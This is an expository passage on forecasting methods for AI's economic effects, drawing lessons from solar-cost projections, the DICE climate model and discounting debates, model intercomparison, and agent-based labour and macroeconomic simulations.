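A forecast of AI's effects can be wrong about workers in the same way. A model in which displaced accountants can quickly become electricians will predict low unemployment no matter how fast AI spreads. The Anthropic Institute's two-group model slows such moves, but it does not distinguish between regions.

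The size of the trade losses is a poor guide to the size of any losses AI might cause, though. Autor and colleagues compared the China shock with the decline of American coal mining since the 1980s and found similar kinds of effects, but of different sizes. Coal mining and furniture making resemble each other more than either resembles office work, since both employed many people in a few places.

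Accountants and programmers work in almost every city, so AI is less likely than imports were to take away a town's main employer, except in places that specialise in call centres or other outsourced office work. But moving would also help workers less. A furniture worker could in principle move to a region where factories were still hiring, while an accountant replaced by software would find the same software in use everywhere. The main difficulty would then be learning a new occupation, and if AI affected many occupations at once, it would be hard to know which one to learn.

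The two shocks may also harm different age groups. Towns exposed to Chinese imports recovered largely because young people took their first jobs in growing services. In the American payroll data on AI, the early losses are among the young. If that continues, a similar recovery would be harder.

Losses from AI would also be harder to measure. Autor and colleagues compared exposed towns with towns that had few factories, but if AI affects every city, researchers will have no unaffected cities for comparison. They can compare occupations instead, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues did, but workers who change occupation drop out of their original group. Records that follow the same people from job to job, like those used in *Places versus People*, avoid this problem, so a labour ministry would do well to start collecting them before any large losses occur.

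## Climate and energy models

Models of energy and climate, like models of AI, have to follow changes over decades, whereas the NAFTA models left out the years that workers needed to adjust. Governments have used energy and climate models for long enough that people can check many of the results. Detailed energy models badly underestimated solar power, largely because modellers limited how fast it could spread and how cheap it could get. DICE, the best-known model in climate economics, is small and simple, but its recommended policy depends on a few numbers that are very hard to measure.

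### Solar power projections

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises mostly rich countries on energy policy, publishes a *World Energy Outlook* every year. The table compares some of its projections for solar panels with what happened. In full sunlight, a gigawatt (GW) of panels produces about as much power as a large nuclear reactor.

| Outlook | Projection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
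| 2002 to 2010 | 1–5 GW added in 2015 | 50 GW |
| 2010 | About 85 GW in total by the end of 2017 | 402 GW |
| 2018, baseline | Yearly additions decline steadily until 2035 | They rose from 99 GW in 2017 to over 600 GW in 2025 |
| 2022, net-zero scenario | Yearly additions peak at 657 GW in 2040 | They were already close to that in 2025 |

The 2015 figures come from *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017) in Unearthed, which the campaign group Greenpeace publishes, and the 2017 figures from DW's *Is the IEA underestimating renewables?* (2018). pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) describes the 2018 baseline. For 2025, the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) gives solar additions of just over 600 GW, while pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026) gives 664 GW. *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* points out that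 the IEA raised its starting point every year to match recent installations, then assumed installations would stay at about that level.

The IEA told DW that its outlooks contain "scenarios, not forecasts or predictions", based on governments' existing policies. This is a fair answer when a government later introduced a subsidy that nobody could have assumed. But the IEA also publishes a five-year forecast of renewable energy, and Carbon Brief's *IEA’s renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after ‘largest ever’ revision* shows that it had to raise this forecast sharply too.

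Academic models had the same problem. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,905 projections by nine modelling teams of how fast the cost of installing solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projection was 2.6 percent a year and none reached 6 percent, but the actual fall was 15 percent a year. A system that cost $100 in 2010 would have cost $77 in 2020 under the average projection and at least $54 under any of them. The actual cost was about $20.

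The IEA did forecast some things well. Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer of LUT University in Finland, who favour a fully renewable energy system, reviewed its outlooks from 1993 to 2022. They report in pv magazine that the projections of total energy demand were largely accurate. Demand changes slowly, whereas the energy supplied by solar panels grew by 44 percent a year for thirty years.

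### Growth limits and cost floors

Many of the academic models already included the fact that solar panels get cheaper as companies make more of them, but limits that modellers added caused problems. Many integrated assessment models of the economy and the climate assume that investors know all future costs. Such investors would see that solar power becomes very cheap once enough of it exists, and would build it faster than any real industry could. To prevent this, modellers cap how fast solar can grow and often set a minimum cost for it.

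If growth is capped at 15 percent a year, solar output can at most quadruple in ten years, whereas at 44 percent a year it grows 38-fold. The cap also keeps the cost high, because companies that make fewer panels learn less, and the high cost makes solar less attractive in the next period. Some limit on growth must exist, since factories and grid connections take time to build. But Way and colleagues found that actual costs had repeatedly fallen below the cost floors the models assumed, and they knew of no evidence for having such floors.

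Acemoglu's AI forecast has a similar limit. It fixes the share of tasks where AI is profitable at 23 percent, which works like a cost floor because it implies that AI gets no cheaper for ten years.

### The experience curve

In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright observed that the cost of making an aeroplane fell by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever built doubled. Economists call this relationship an experience curve, or Wright's law:

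cost = c₀ × (Q / Q₀)^(−w)

Q is cumulative production, c₀ is the cost when cumulative production was Q₀, and w determines how quickly the cost falls as Q grows. If each doubling of Q cuts the cost by 20 percent, a typical estimate for solar panels, w is 0.32.

Suppose a solar panel costs $100 when the world has 85 GW installed, the total that the IEA's 2010 outlook implied for 2017, and that the cost falls by 20 percent (the learning rate) each time installed capacity doubles. At the 402 GW that actually existed in 2017, the panel would cost $61. A forecaster who knew the learning rate exactly but used the IEA's figure for capacity would therefore have overestimated the cost by about 65 percent.

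Under a simpler rule, which generalises Moore's law for computer chips, costs fall by a fixed percentage every year regardless of production. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, explain why the two rules usually give similar forecasts. If cumulative production doubles every two years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20 percent, the cost falls by 10.6 percent every year, so the data fit both rules equally well.

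If the cost of solar panels falls with time, a government can wait and buy cheap panels later, but if it falls with production, buying panels now makes them cheaper for everybody. Lower prices also lead people to buy more panels, an effect that Lafond and colleagues deliberately left out. An accurate forecast from an experience curve is therefore weak evidence that subsidies caused the fall in cost. METR's trend in AI time horizons has the same limitation. It depends only on the date, so a government can't use it to predict what would happen if companies spent half as much on computing.

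### Testing simple rules on past technologies

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested the yearly rule on 53 technologies, including transistors, polystyrene, beer and solar panels. They took six years of prices for a technology, calculated the average yearly change, extended it up to 20 years ahead and compared the result with the real price. Repeating this from every possible starting year gave 6,391 forecasts. The forecasts showed no significant bias up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted.

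Their main achievement was to predict the size of the errors. In the simplest version of their method, the expected squared error (measured on the logarithm of the price) is roughly

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

where K is the typical size of a yearly surprise, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term in the brackets comes from surprises that will accumulate in future, and the second from not knowing the true trend. For a forecast ten years ahead based on five yearly changes, the brackets contain 10 + 20. With 33 yearly changes, they contain 10 + 3. The real errors were larger than this version implies, because a good or bad year tends to affect the next one, but a correction for that matched them well.

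METR's record of AI time horizons goes back only to 2019. If time horizons behaved like these technologies, most of the error in a ten-year forecast would come from not knowing the trend, before accounting for any change caused by AI doing research.

Farmer and Lafond had 33 yearly changes in solar panel prices, which fell by about 10 percent a year on average. Their rule gives a central forecast of about 15 cents a watt in 2030, down from 82 cents in 2013. They put the chance that panels would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5 percent. A government could use such a forecast without believing the central figure, because the forecast also shows how wrong that figure might be.

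Way and colleagues similarly tested the experience curve on solar power, wind power and batteries, and most later costs fell inside its 95 percent ranges. This comparison somewhat favors the curve, because they gave it the true production figures for later years, while the detailed models had to project production as well. But they also cite a 2010 forecast of 2020 solar costs, made with Wright's law, that was far more accurate than any projection from the IEA or the integrated assessment models at the time.

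The simple rule was more accurate at predicting one price. Governments use the detailed models to work out where to build power lines and how a carbon tax would affect steelmakers, and the simple rule can't be used for either. When Way and colleagues estimated the cost of replacing fossil fuels, they had to assume how much solar and wind power people would build each year.

### Where extrapolation breaks down

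Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear power, whose costs had risen. Their test therefore supports extending a trend for a technology that is already getting cheaper, but it doesn't help a government choose among technologies that have no cost record yet.

Extrapolating quantities is riskier than extrapolating costs. In an appendix, Farmer and Lafond calculated that solar energy would supply 20 percent of the world's energy by 2027 if it kept growing by 42.5 percent a year. They warned that production was more likely than cost to depart from its trend, and production has since done so. pv magazine reports that solar now meets 9 percent of electricity demand. Electricity accounts for about 40 percent of energy use, so solar supplies perhaps 4 percent of all energy. For comparison, Farmer and Lafond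 quoted an optimistic IEA scenario in which solar reached 16 percent of electricity only in 2050, a pace that now looks far too slow.

A change in policy can also break a trend within months. *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* (Øvrebø, 2026) reports that the IEA expects the world to add 547 GW of solar power in 2026, down from 634 GW in 2025. This would be the first fall in over a decade. The main cause is a reform that makes Chinese producers sell their electricity on the open market, at much lower prices than before. The research company BloombergNEF cut its forecast for 2026 from 649 to 556 GW between August and November.

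The IEA now expects solar additions of 632 GW in 2030, about the same as in 2025. Its earlier flat projections were too low, but this time BloombergNEF expects a similar figure, 658 GW. BloombergNEF thinks several large markets are becoming saturated, with solar plants having to switch off for more hours to protect the grid. Lopez, Keiner and Breyer had expected the world to reach 1,000 GW a year between 2025 and 2030, so the IEA's critics may turn out to have been too optimistic.

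*Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* (Elder, Moreno-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) argues against using energy models for prediction at all. Suppose a model builds 20 to 50 percent more wind power when the government covers some of the investors' risk. The paper would have modelers report the mechanism, that lower risk reduces interest rates and makes wind farms cheaper to finance, rather than present the percentage as a forecast. They would then try to disprove the mechanism with other evidence. The paper also argues that adding detail to a model does not remove uncertainty. With 15 independent uncertain inputs, there is about an even chance that at least one ends up more than two standard deviations from its expected value.

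This seems right for whole energy systems and for most models of AI's effect on the economy. It is too strong when applied to the price of a mass-produced technology with decades of data, because the simple rules have predicted such prices well.

### How DICE works

Way and colleagues estimated that, because clean energy is getting cheaper, replacing fossil fuels by about 2050 would probably save money compared with keeping them, even without counting climate damage. The size of the saving depends on the discount rate, which is how much less a dollar counts for each year it lies in the future. The expected saving was about $12 trillion at a rate of 1.4 percent and $5 trillion at 5 percent. The discount rate matters much more in DICE, where people pay to cut emissions now to avoid damage later.

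William Nordhaus, who shared the 2018 Nobel Prize in economics for his work on climate change, has developed DICE, a model of the world economy and climate, since the early 1990s. In the model, capital and labour produce the world's output. Production releases carbon dioxide, which warms the planet, and warming destroys part of later output. One representative agent divides what remains between consumption, investment and cutting emissions. The recommended policy is the path that gives the highest total welfare over several centuries, with later welfare counting for less. The model also calculates a carbon price, the tax per tonne of carbon dioxide that would lead firms to follow that path.

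The damage function says how much output each level of warming destroys. In one version of DICE, the share of output that survives is

1 / (1 + (T/20.46)²)

where T is the warming in degrees Celsius. The economist Martin Weitzman thought this far too mild at high temperatures. In *GHG Targets as Insurance Against Catastrophic Climate Damages* (2012), he added a second term, (T/6.081)^6.754, to the bottom of the fraction. He chose it so that 6 °C of warming would destroy half of output.

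| Warming | Output lost, DICE | Output lost, Weitzman |
|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| 3 °C | 2.1% | 2.9% |
| 4 °C | 3.7% | 8.9% |
| 6 °C | 7.9% | 50% |
| 12 °C | 26% | 99% |

The two curves are almost identical below 2 °C of warming, and the world has not yet warmed that much, so no measurement of past damage can show which is right.

The discount rate in such models usually follows a formula that the mathematician Frank Ramsey worked out in 1928:

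discount rate = ρ + η × growth rate of consumption

Here ρ is how much less people's welfare counts for each year it lies in the future, and η is how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to somebody twice as rich. In the 2016 version of DICE, ρ is 1.5 percent and η is 1.45. The Stern Review, a 2006 report for the British government, set ρ at 0.1 percent, because it saw no ethical reason to count future people for less, and η at 1. With growth of 2 percent a year, the discount rate is 4.4 percent with Nordhaus's numbers and 2.1 percent with Stern's. (Stern's published 1.4 percent assumes slower growth.)

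Suppose world output is $100 trillion today and grows by 2 percent a year, reaching $724 trillion 100 years from now. A policy would limit warming in that future year to 3 °C instead of 4 °C. The table shows the most it would be worth paying today to avoid the extra damage in that one year.

| Damage function | Nordhaus's discount rate | Stern's discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| DICE | $0.15 trillion | $1.4 trillion |
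| Weitzman | $0.58 trillion | $5.4 trillion |

The highest figure is 35 times the lowest. If the policy cost $1 trillion today, an analyst using Nordhaus's discount rate would reject it with either damage function, and one using Stern's would accept it with either. Nordhaus's DICE model is also very sensitive to the discount rate. *Revisiting the Social Cost of Carbon* (2017) gives the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2015 as $31 with Nordhaus's discounting and $197 with Stern's.

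### Pindyck, Weitzman and Nordhaus's replies

Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, called models like DICE "close to useless" for policy in *Climate Change Policy: What Do the Models Tell Us?* (2013). He argued that modellers choose the discount rate more or less arbitrarily, invent the damage function without theory or data, and learn nothing about the risk of catastrophe, which matters most. In his view, the equations make guesses look like science. He later surveyed experts instead, and their answers implied an average damage of over $200 a tonne of carbon dioxide, or $80 to $100 after he removed outliers and kept only the most confident experts. The estimate still depended heavily on his judgement about whom to include.

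Weitzman showed in 2009 that, under plausible uncertainty about the climate, the expected loss from warming can be unlimited. The small chance of extreme warming then outweighs everything that a standard cost-benefit analysis counts. Suppose each extra degree of warming is half as likely as the one before but does three times as much harm. Each degree then adds one and a half times as much to the expected loss as the previous one, and the total has no limit. If each degree were instead a quarter as likely as the one before, it would add only three quarters as much, and the total would be finite.

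Nordhaus replied that this result holds only under special conditions, in which the likelihood of extreme outcomes falls slowly enough and the loss of welfare grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. He added that people would learn about a coming disaster over decades and could cut emissions faster. He defended his discount rate as the return people actually get on other investments, arguing that if a government can earn 4 percent elsewhere, putting the money into a climate project that returns 2 percent leaves future generations poorer. He also pointed out that, by the Stern Review's reasoning, people today should give up more than half of a year's consumption to prevent a loss of 0.1 percent of consumption that starts two centuries from now and lasts forever.

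His reply on discounting is good if the government would make the other investment and pass it on to later generations, but rejecting a climate project does not commit the government to doing so. His reply on catastrophe is weaker for damage that people can't reverse once they notice it.

Later revisions moved towards the critics' position. In *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon* (2024), Lint Barrage and Nordhaus raised the estimated damage at 3 °C of warming from about 2 to about 3 percent of output and lowered the discount rate to account for risk. Warming in 2100 under the recommended policy fell from about 3.5 °C in the 2016 version to below 3 °C. Hänsel, Drupp and colleagues had already gone further in *Climate Economics Support for the UN Climate Targets* (2020), which updated the climate equations and the damage function and used the discounting that a typical expert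 recommended. Its best policy kept warming below 2 °C. The same basic model can therefore support either slow or fast cuts in emissions, so the argument has to be about its inputs.

### A DICE for AI

Max Reddel uses DICE as his example of what AI governance should avoid. He argues that adding an AI takeoff, a rapid rise in AI's abilities, to a model like DICE could lead to the wrong policies. He objects that such a model assumes equilibrium and perfect foresight and would miss struggles for power, in addition to his general complaints that models assume rational actors and hide inequality.

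Several of these objections are specific to DICE. Its agent plans centuries ahead with full knowledge of what will happen. That assumption is strange for climate change and worse for AI, where even OpenAI's researchers did not expect their model to solve a Millennium problem. DICE also uses five-year time steps, and an AI takeoff could begin and end within one step. But a modeller can shorten the steps, and other aggregate models do not assume perfect foresight or full equilibrium. In the Anthropic Institute's model, for example, wages adjust slowly.

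The objection about inequality applies to every model with a single representative agent. Dividing the agent into groups, as Nordhaus's regional version of DICE does, captures differences between those groups but not within them. Reddel's point about power is the hardest to answer. Totals of output or capital cannot represent a government taking over an AI company, or two companies skipping safety tests because each fears the other will release first.

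The damage function would probably cause the most trouble, and Reddel says less about it. Charles Jones, who co-wrote the Institute's model, had earlier built a model close to a DICE for AI in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In one example, AI raises growth to 10 percent a year but also has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. A representative person decides how long to keep using it. They should stop once a year of life is worth ten times their annual consumption, because ten is the ratio of the growth rate to the annual risk.

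Jones starts with a year of life worth six times yearly consumption, and this ratio rises as people get richer. If η is 1, the ratio reaches ten after about 40 years, when the cumulative risk of extinction is one in three. If η is 2, it reaches ten in less than five years, at a cumulative risk of about 4 percent. Climate economists have used both values. The model is useful because it shows how much the result depends on η, but a government could not take either answer as advice. The 1 percent annual risk is also an assumption, with even less evidence behind it than estimates of damage at 6 °C of warming, and a simulation with a million agents would still need a figure for it.

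### Running several models on the same inputs

Climate scientists reduce their dependence on any one model by comparing many. Since 1995, research groups around the world have run their models on the same experiments in the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project. In one experiment, each group abruptly quadruples the carbon dioxide in its model and uses the resulting warming to estimate how much a doubling would eventually warm the planet. In the project's sixth round, these estimates ranged from 1.8 to 5.6 °C. The groups had used the same carbon dioxide increase, so the spread came from differences between the models, and researchers traced much of it to how the models simulate clouds. Evidence from past temperatures then suggested that the models with the highest estimates overstated warming.

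In 2010, the American government estimated climate damage with three models, DICE, PAGE and FUND, using the same population, growth, emissions and discount rates, and the same uncertainty about warming. At a discount rate of 3 percent, the average damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide was $28 in DICE, $30 in PAGE and $6 in FUND. Officials using only DICE would not have known that another respectable model gave about a fifth of its figure. FUND's figure was lower partly because, in that model, moderate warming and extra carbon dioxide help farmers.

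Agreement between models can still mislead. The 2,905 solar projections came from AMPERE, a model comparison project. All nine teams projected that costs would fall by less than 6 percent a year, and all of them underestimated the decline. Comparing models on common inputs can show where they differ, but a mistake that all the modellers share will look like a consensus.

The work covered in earlier sections provides only parts of such a comparison for AI's economic effects. Cunningham's compilation puts 14 forecasts side by side, but each uses its own assumptions about AI. The MIT Stone Center's calculator applies one formula to different economists' inputs. Karger and colleagues gave all participants the same scenarios, but asked them for forecasts instead of running models.

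Published results hint at what a proper comparison might find. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, Hulten's theorem and the Institute's own model give nearly the same results by 2030, and the larger differences from GATE come later. Running the models to 2040 on common inputs would show how much of that gap comes from GATE's feedback between growth and further automation. It would also help settle whether Cunningham or Karger and colleagues are right about the main source of economists' disagreement.

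The organisers would have to vary the shared inputs as well. Acemoglu's estimate and the Institute's scenarios use the same exposure ratings from early 2023. If those ratings are too low, both results will be too low, however closely they agree.

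## Agent-based models of the economy

Comparing models on the same inputs cannot reveal an effect that all of them leave out, such as workers being unable to enter the occupations that are hiring. Max Reddel proposes addressing this with agent-based models, which simulate many separate people, firms or other actors whose interactions produce the economy's totals. ("Agent" here means any simulated actor, not an AI system.) These models have shown how displaced workers can get stuck between occupations. A prominent one has forecast a whole economy about as well as a one-line statistical rule.

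### From rules to a simulated economy

The modeller first chooses the actors and their characteristics, such as a worker's occupation and savings. The modeller also gives each actor rules, such as that an unemployed worker applies for one job a month, and decides who can deal with whom, such as which jobs a worker can apply for and which banks lend to which firms. The modeller calibrates the numbers in these rules, perhaps so that the simulated economy has the same unemployment rate as a real one. A computer then applies all the rules month after month. Many rules involve chance, so the modeller runs the simulation hundreds of times and reports the average and the spread.

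Suppose 100 bookkeepers lose their jobs in each of two economies, and each economy has 100 vacancies. Payroll clerk jobs make up 90 of the vacancies in the first economy and 10 in the second, and the rest are for electricians. A bookkeeper can become a payroll clerk but not an electrician. Each month, every unemployed bookkeeper applies for one payroll job at random, and every employer with applicants hires one of them. The table shows roughly how many bookkeepers are still unemployed, averaged over many runs. The last column shows what would happen if bookkeepers could do both jobs.

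| Time | 90 payroll jobs, 10 electrician jobs | 10 payroll jobs, 90 electrician jobs | Bookkeepers can do any job |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 month | 39 | 90 | 37 |
| After 2 months | 18 | 90 | 13 |
| After 3 months | 11 | 90 | 5 |
| In the end | 10 | 90 | 0 |

In an aggregate model that counts only job seekers and vacancies, the two economies are identical. Even in the last column, the jobs take months to fill because some vacancies get several applicants and others get none. The results also vary by chance, so in the first economy 55 bookkeepers might find work in the first month of one run and 67 in another.

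Anyone could work out the bottom row by hand, but that becomes impractical with hundreds of occupations, partly because people who change occupation compete with those already working in the one they enter.

### A map of 464 occupations

A larger version of this example uses data on how often Americans moved between 464 occupations from 2010 to 2017. In this model, by del Rio-Chanona, Mealy and colleagues (2019), in *Automation and occupational mobility*, an unemployed worker from occupation i applies to occupation j with

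probability = v_j × A_ij / (the sum of v × A over all occupations)

Here v_j is the number of vacancies in occupation j, and A_ij measures how often people who leave a job in occupation i go to occupation j. Suppose 60 percent of former dispatchers become clerks and 30 percent become drivers, but there are 10 vacancies for clerks and 40 for drivers. Multiplying each share by the number of vacancies gives 6 for clerks and 12 for drivers, so a dispatcher would be twice as likely to apply for a driving job as for a clerical one.

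In the model by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, employers lay off 1.6 percent of workers at random each period and open vacancies equal to 1.2 percent of their jobs. They lay off more people in occupations where they want fewer workers, and open more vacancies where they want more. The researchers fitted the model to how American unemployment and vacancies moved together from 2008 to 2018.

They then simulated automation by treating Frey and Osborne's probability for each occupation as the share of its jobs that would disappear, mostly within about ten years. They kept the total number of jobs constant by assuming that working hours fall and other occupations grow. With the real pattern of moves between occupations, unemployment still rose from 5.3 percent to a peak of 6.7 percent, and long-term unemployment rose from 2.0 to 2.6 percent. When they let everyone move to any occupation equally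 easily, unemployment rose only from 4.1 to 4.7 percent, and long-term unemployment hardly changed.

This is probably because related occupations tend to have similar automation scores, so a displaced worker's usual alternatives are shrinking too. When del Rio-Chanona and colleagues shuffled the scores at random among occupations, the results supported this explanation.

A worker's own automation score can therefore be a poor guide to the risk of unemployment. Dispatchers and pharmacy aides both score 72 percent, but long-term unemployment rose by 19 percent among dispatchers and fell by about as much among pharmacy aides. Childcare workers score lower than statistical technicians, yet they could face more unemployment because many people displaced from other jobs could move into childcare. The later journal version, *Occupational mobility and automation*, adds that long-term unemployment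 was more likely to rise in low-wage occupations than in high-wage ones. Dworkin (2019), in *Network-driven differences in mobility and optimal transitions among automatable jobs*, linked jobs by the skills they require instead of by observed moves. This network also made automation harder on workers in some sectors and easier on workers in others.

The rise of 1.4 percentage points depends on Frey and Osborne's scores, which predicted later employment poorly. The model also ignores wages and assumes workers can move anywhere in the country at no cost, which is unrealistic, as the towns hit by Chinese imports show. The rise is therefore not a forecast of what AI will do, but a labour ministry could use the ranking of occupations to decide whom to retrain first. A ranking based on an automation score alone would be worse.

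The benefit seems to come from the map of occupations rather than from simulating individuals. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues wrote equations for the expected number of workers in each occupation, which gave nearly the same results as a simulation of 1.5 million people. An aggregate model with 464 groups of workers, instead of the two in the Anthropic Institute's model, could therefore have produced much the same finding.

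### Debt and the 2008 financial crisis

Modelling actors separately matters more when they owe each other money. Macroeconomists took up agent-based models more widely after the 2008 financial crisis, which central banks' usual models had not predicted. Those were dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, in which households and firms plan ahead knowing how the economy works, while random shocks push it off course. Poledna, Miess and colleagues (2023) write in *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model* that pre-crisis versions "rather neglected the financial sphere".

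A model with one representative household makes debt easy to neglect, because loans between households cancel out. Suppose half of all households have borrowed from the other half, and a rise in interest rates costs each borrower $5,000 a year. Borrowers cut their spending by $5,000, while lenders spend only $1,000 of their extra income. Spending falls by an average of $2,000 per household, which puts some people out of work. In the model with one household, spending would not change, because the household would pay the extra interest to itself.

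Banks can make such a fall much worse. Suppose a bank has $100 in assets, $95 in debts and $5 of its own capital, and always keeps its capital equal to 5 percent of its assets. If its assets lose 3 percent, its capital drops to $2, which supports only $40 in assets, so it has to sell $57 of its remaining $97. Those sales push down the price of similar assets at other banks, which then have to sell too. An agent-based modeller only has to give each bank the 5 percent rule and let prices respond to sales, and the crisis follows from the banks' interaction.

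The lack of banks was only one reason for the failure. *Scaling and forecasting in a data-driven agent-based model* (Di Domenico, Catalano and Riccetti, 2025) cites a finding that DSGE models, purely statistical models and official forecasts all missed the recession and forecast poorly even after it began. The statistical models did not assume that households are rational, so dropping that assumption would not have been enough to predict the recession. Agent-based models had no better record. Poledna and colleagues present their agent-based model, first circulated in 2020, as the first that could compete with standard models at forecasting.

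DSGE modelers also had a good reply. Some had built models with credit in the 1990s, and after the crisis others quickly added indebted banks and households to the standard versions. Poledna and colleagues cite a comparison in which models with these additions forecast better than those without them during financial distress, but not in calm periods. A central bank would have to know which kind of period it was in to choose the better model.

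Other economists replaced the representative household with many households that differ in wealth, creating heterogeneous agent New Keynesian (HANK) models. These models can represent borrowers who cut spending by more than lenders raise it. Most still assume that households have correct expectations, given what they know, and economists have rarely used them for forecasting. Poledna and colleagues acknowledge that such changes could bring DSGE models closer to their own agent-based model. The main remaining differences are that people in agent-based models follow rules of thumb and markets can fail to clear.

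### A forecasting test on Austria

Poledna and colleagues built a model with a separate actor for every person and firm in Austria, with the firms divided into 64 industries. Households spend a fixed share of the income they expect. Buyers choose sellers at random but are more likely to pick large or cheap ones. A firm plans to produce what customers wanted last quarter, adjusted for the growth it expects in the whole economy. Everyone forecasts growth and inflation with the same simple rule, which extrapolates from the latest figures. Most of the numbers in these rules come directly from national accounts, tax data, the census and banking regulations.

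They started the model from 39 quarters between 2010 and 2019, ran it 500 times from each, and compared the average of those runs with what happened up to 12 quarters later. The table gives the typical error in the GDP forecasts as a percentage of GDP, calculated from their published comparisons.

| Model | 1 quarter ahead | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule using only GDP's own last growth rate | 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
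| Statistical model of eight series | 0.5 | 1.8 | 4.1 | 5.8 |
| The same, with long-run links between the series | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| DSGE model | 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Agent-based model | 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 3.0 |

The agent-based model's error three years ahead is about half that of the eight-series model. But the rule that uses only GDP's last growth rate does just as well, so the eight-series model is a weak benchmark. The version with long-run links has the smallest error at every horizon. Most of the differences are not statistically significant, which is unsurprising because the test period contains only about three separate three-year stretches. In an earlier version, also called *Economic Forecasting with an Agent-Based Model*, Poledna, Miess and Hommes (2020) said the model could "significantly outperform" standard ones in the long run, whereas the published abstract claims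 only that it can compete with them.

Competitive forecasts are still an achievement for a model that also tracks every firm's sales and every household's income. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Poledna and colleagues used their model to estimate which industries a lockdown would hurt, which a one-line rule cannot do. However, the model's forecasts for individual industries varied in accuracy. Three years ahead, its error was 10 percent smaller than a statistical model's for construction, but nearly four times as large for real estate and 65 percent larger for information and communication, the industry a ministry interested in AI would probably care about most.

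The test also began after the financial crisis, and Austria had no comparable shock during the decade. Di Domenico and colleagues rebuilt the model, confirmed the Austrian results and then applied it to Italy, where it did not predict the debt crisis of 2011 to 2013. The simulated economy soon settled into the same average growth whatever quarter they started from. The model worked best in calm periods, although agent-based models had attracted attention because they might explain crises.

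### Different rules, similar forecasts

Di Domenico and colleagues also varied the number of actors, from one for every 100,000 Austrians to one for every Austrian, and forecast accuracy did not change. They attribute this to the similarity of the actors. All households follow the same spending rule, all firms in an industry produce in the same way, and everybody expects the same growth. In their view, the model works mainly as a statistical model of the whole economy, and the detailed data contribute little to the forecasts. The Crooked Timber post made a similar point about adding variety to standard models.

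Changing the firms' rules made little difference either. Suppose a firm's customers wanted 110 units two quarters ago and 100 last quarter. In one version, firms simply produce last quarter's amount, which is 100. In two others, they also follow the trend, weakly or strongly:

planned output = last quarter's demand + w × (last quarter's demand − the previous quarter's demand)

With w at 0.3 the firm produces 97 units, and with w at 1.3 it produces 87. All three versions forecast about as well as the original overall. But they could predict very different effects from a sudden fall in demand, since firms that follow the trend strongly would cut output, and presumably jobs, much further. A finance ministry could not use the forecasting record to decide which version to trust for such a shock.

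A model with completely different rules can also match Austrian data. In *Evolutionary Dynamics*, Jaraiz (2025) started a simulated Austria with 3,200 workers and no firms. Workers set up firms when they notice unmet demand, buyers and sellers adjust the price they expect by about 0.2 percent after every attempted sale, and firms close when they run out of cash. Consumption in the major industries ended up within 5 percent of the official figures, but Jaraiz had used those figures to set up the model, so the match is not an independent test.

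Poledna and colleagues warn that an agent-based model with enough free parameters can produce almost any result, so reproducing familiar patterns such as booms and slumps is weak evidence that the model is right. They took most of their parameter values from official accounts, which leaves much less room for adjustment. But official accounts don't show how a firm would react to a technology it has never used.

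Small errors in a rule can also have large effects. Suppose each bankruptcy causes an average of 0.9 more among the firm's suppliers and customers. A single bankruptcy then leads to about 10 in total. If the average is 0.98, the total is about 50. If it is 1.1, the bankruptcies can keep spreading until they reach much of the economy. No survey of firms could measure this average precisely enough to show which case applies.

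The physicist Jean-Philippe Bouchaud, who chairs the investment company Capital Fund Management, accepts this limit. In *To make sense of complex systems, send in the agents*, he argues that nobody should take the numbers from such models at face value. He would use the models to discover scenarios that people would not have imagined, and to learn what causes them. This use is sensible and doesn't require choosing one correct set of rules, but deciding what to do about the scenarios requires some other method.

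Computing power is a smaller obstacle. The Austrian test needed 19,500 runs of a model with millions of actors, and Di Domenico and colleagues say exploring such a model takes high-performance computers. Jaraiz, however, used an ordinary laptop. If the number of actors hardly affects the forecasts, an official can start with a small version and use the computing time saved to try different rules.

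### Simulations of an automated economy

In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, Wossnig (2026) examined which taxes could reach the profits from AI. The hybrid model simulates 2,000 households that earn different returns on their wealth, but a single representative firm produces everything, using equations like those in the growth models. The model is also stock-flow consistent, meaning every payment is income for somebody else and every debt is somebody else's asset.

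The main result of the simulation is that taxes on corporate profits or robots missed most of the lasting gain from AI in countries that pay foreign companies for it, while taxes on AI revenue or licence fees reached that gain. For example, if a British firm earns £100 from work done with AI, spends £75 on wages and computing, and pays a £25 licence fee to the American owner of the AI model, it has no profit left and owes no corporation tax. A 10 percent levy on its revenue would still raise £10, and a 30 percent tax on the licence fee would raise £7.50.

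This finding is useful to a finance ministry, but it follows from the accounting and would hold with one household instead of 2,000. Modeling households separately matters for questions about inequality. For example, a 2 percent wealth tax reduced the Gini coefficient for wealth, where 0 is perfect equality, from 0.63 to about 0.15. Wossnig points out that part of this drop is mechanical, because the model transfers shares to the state without their price falling.

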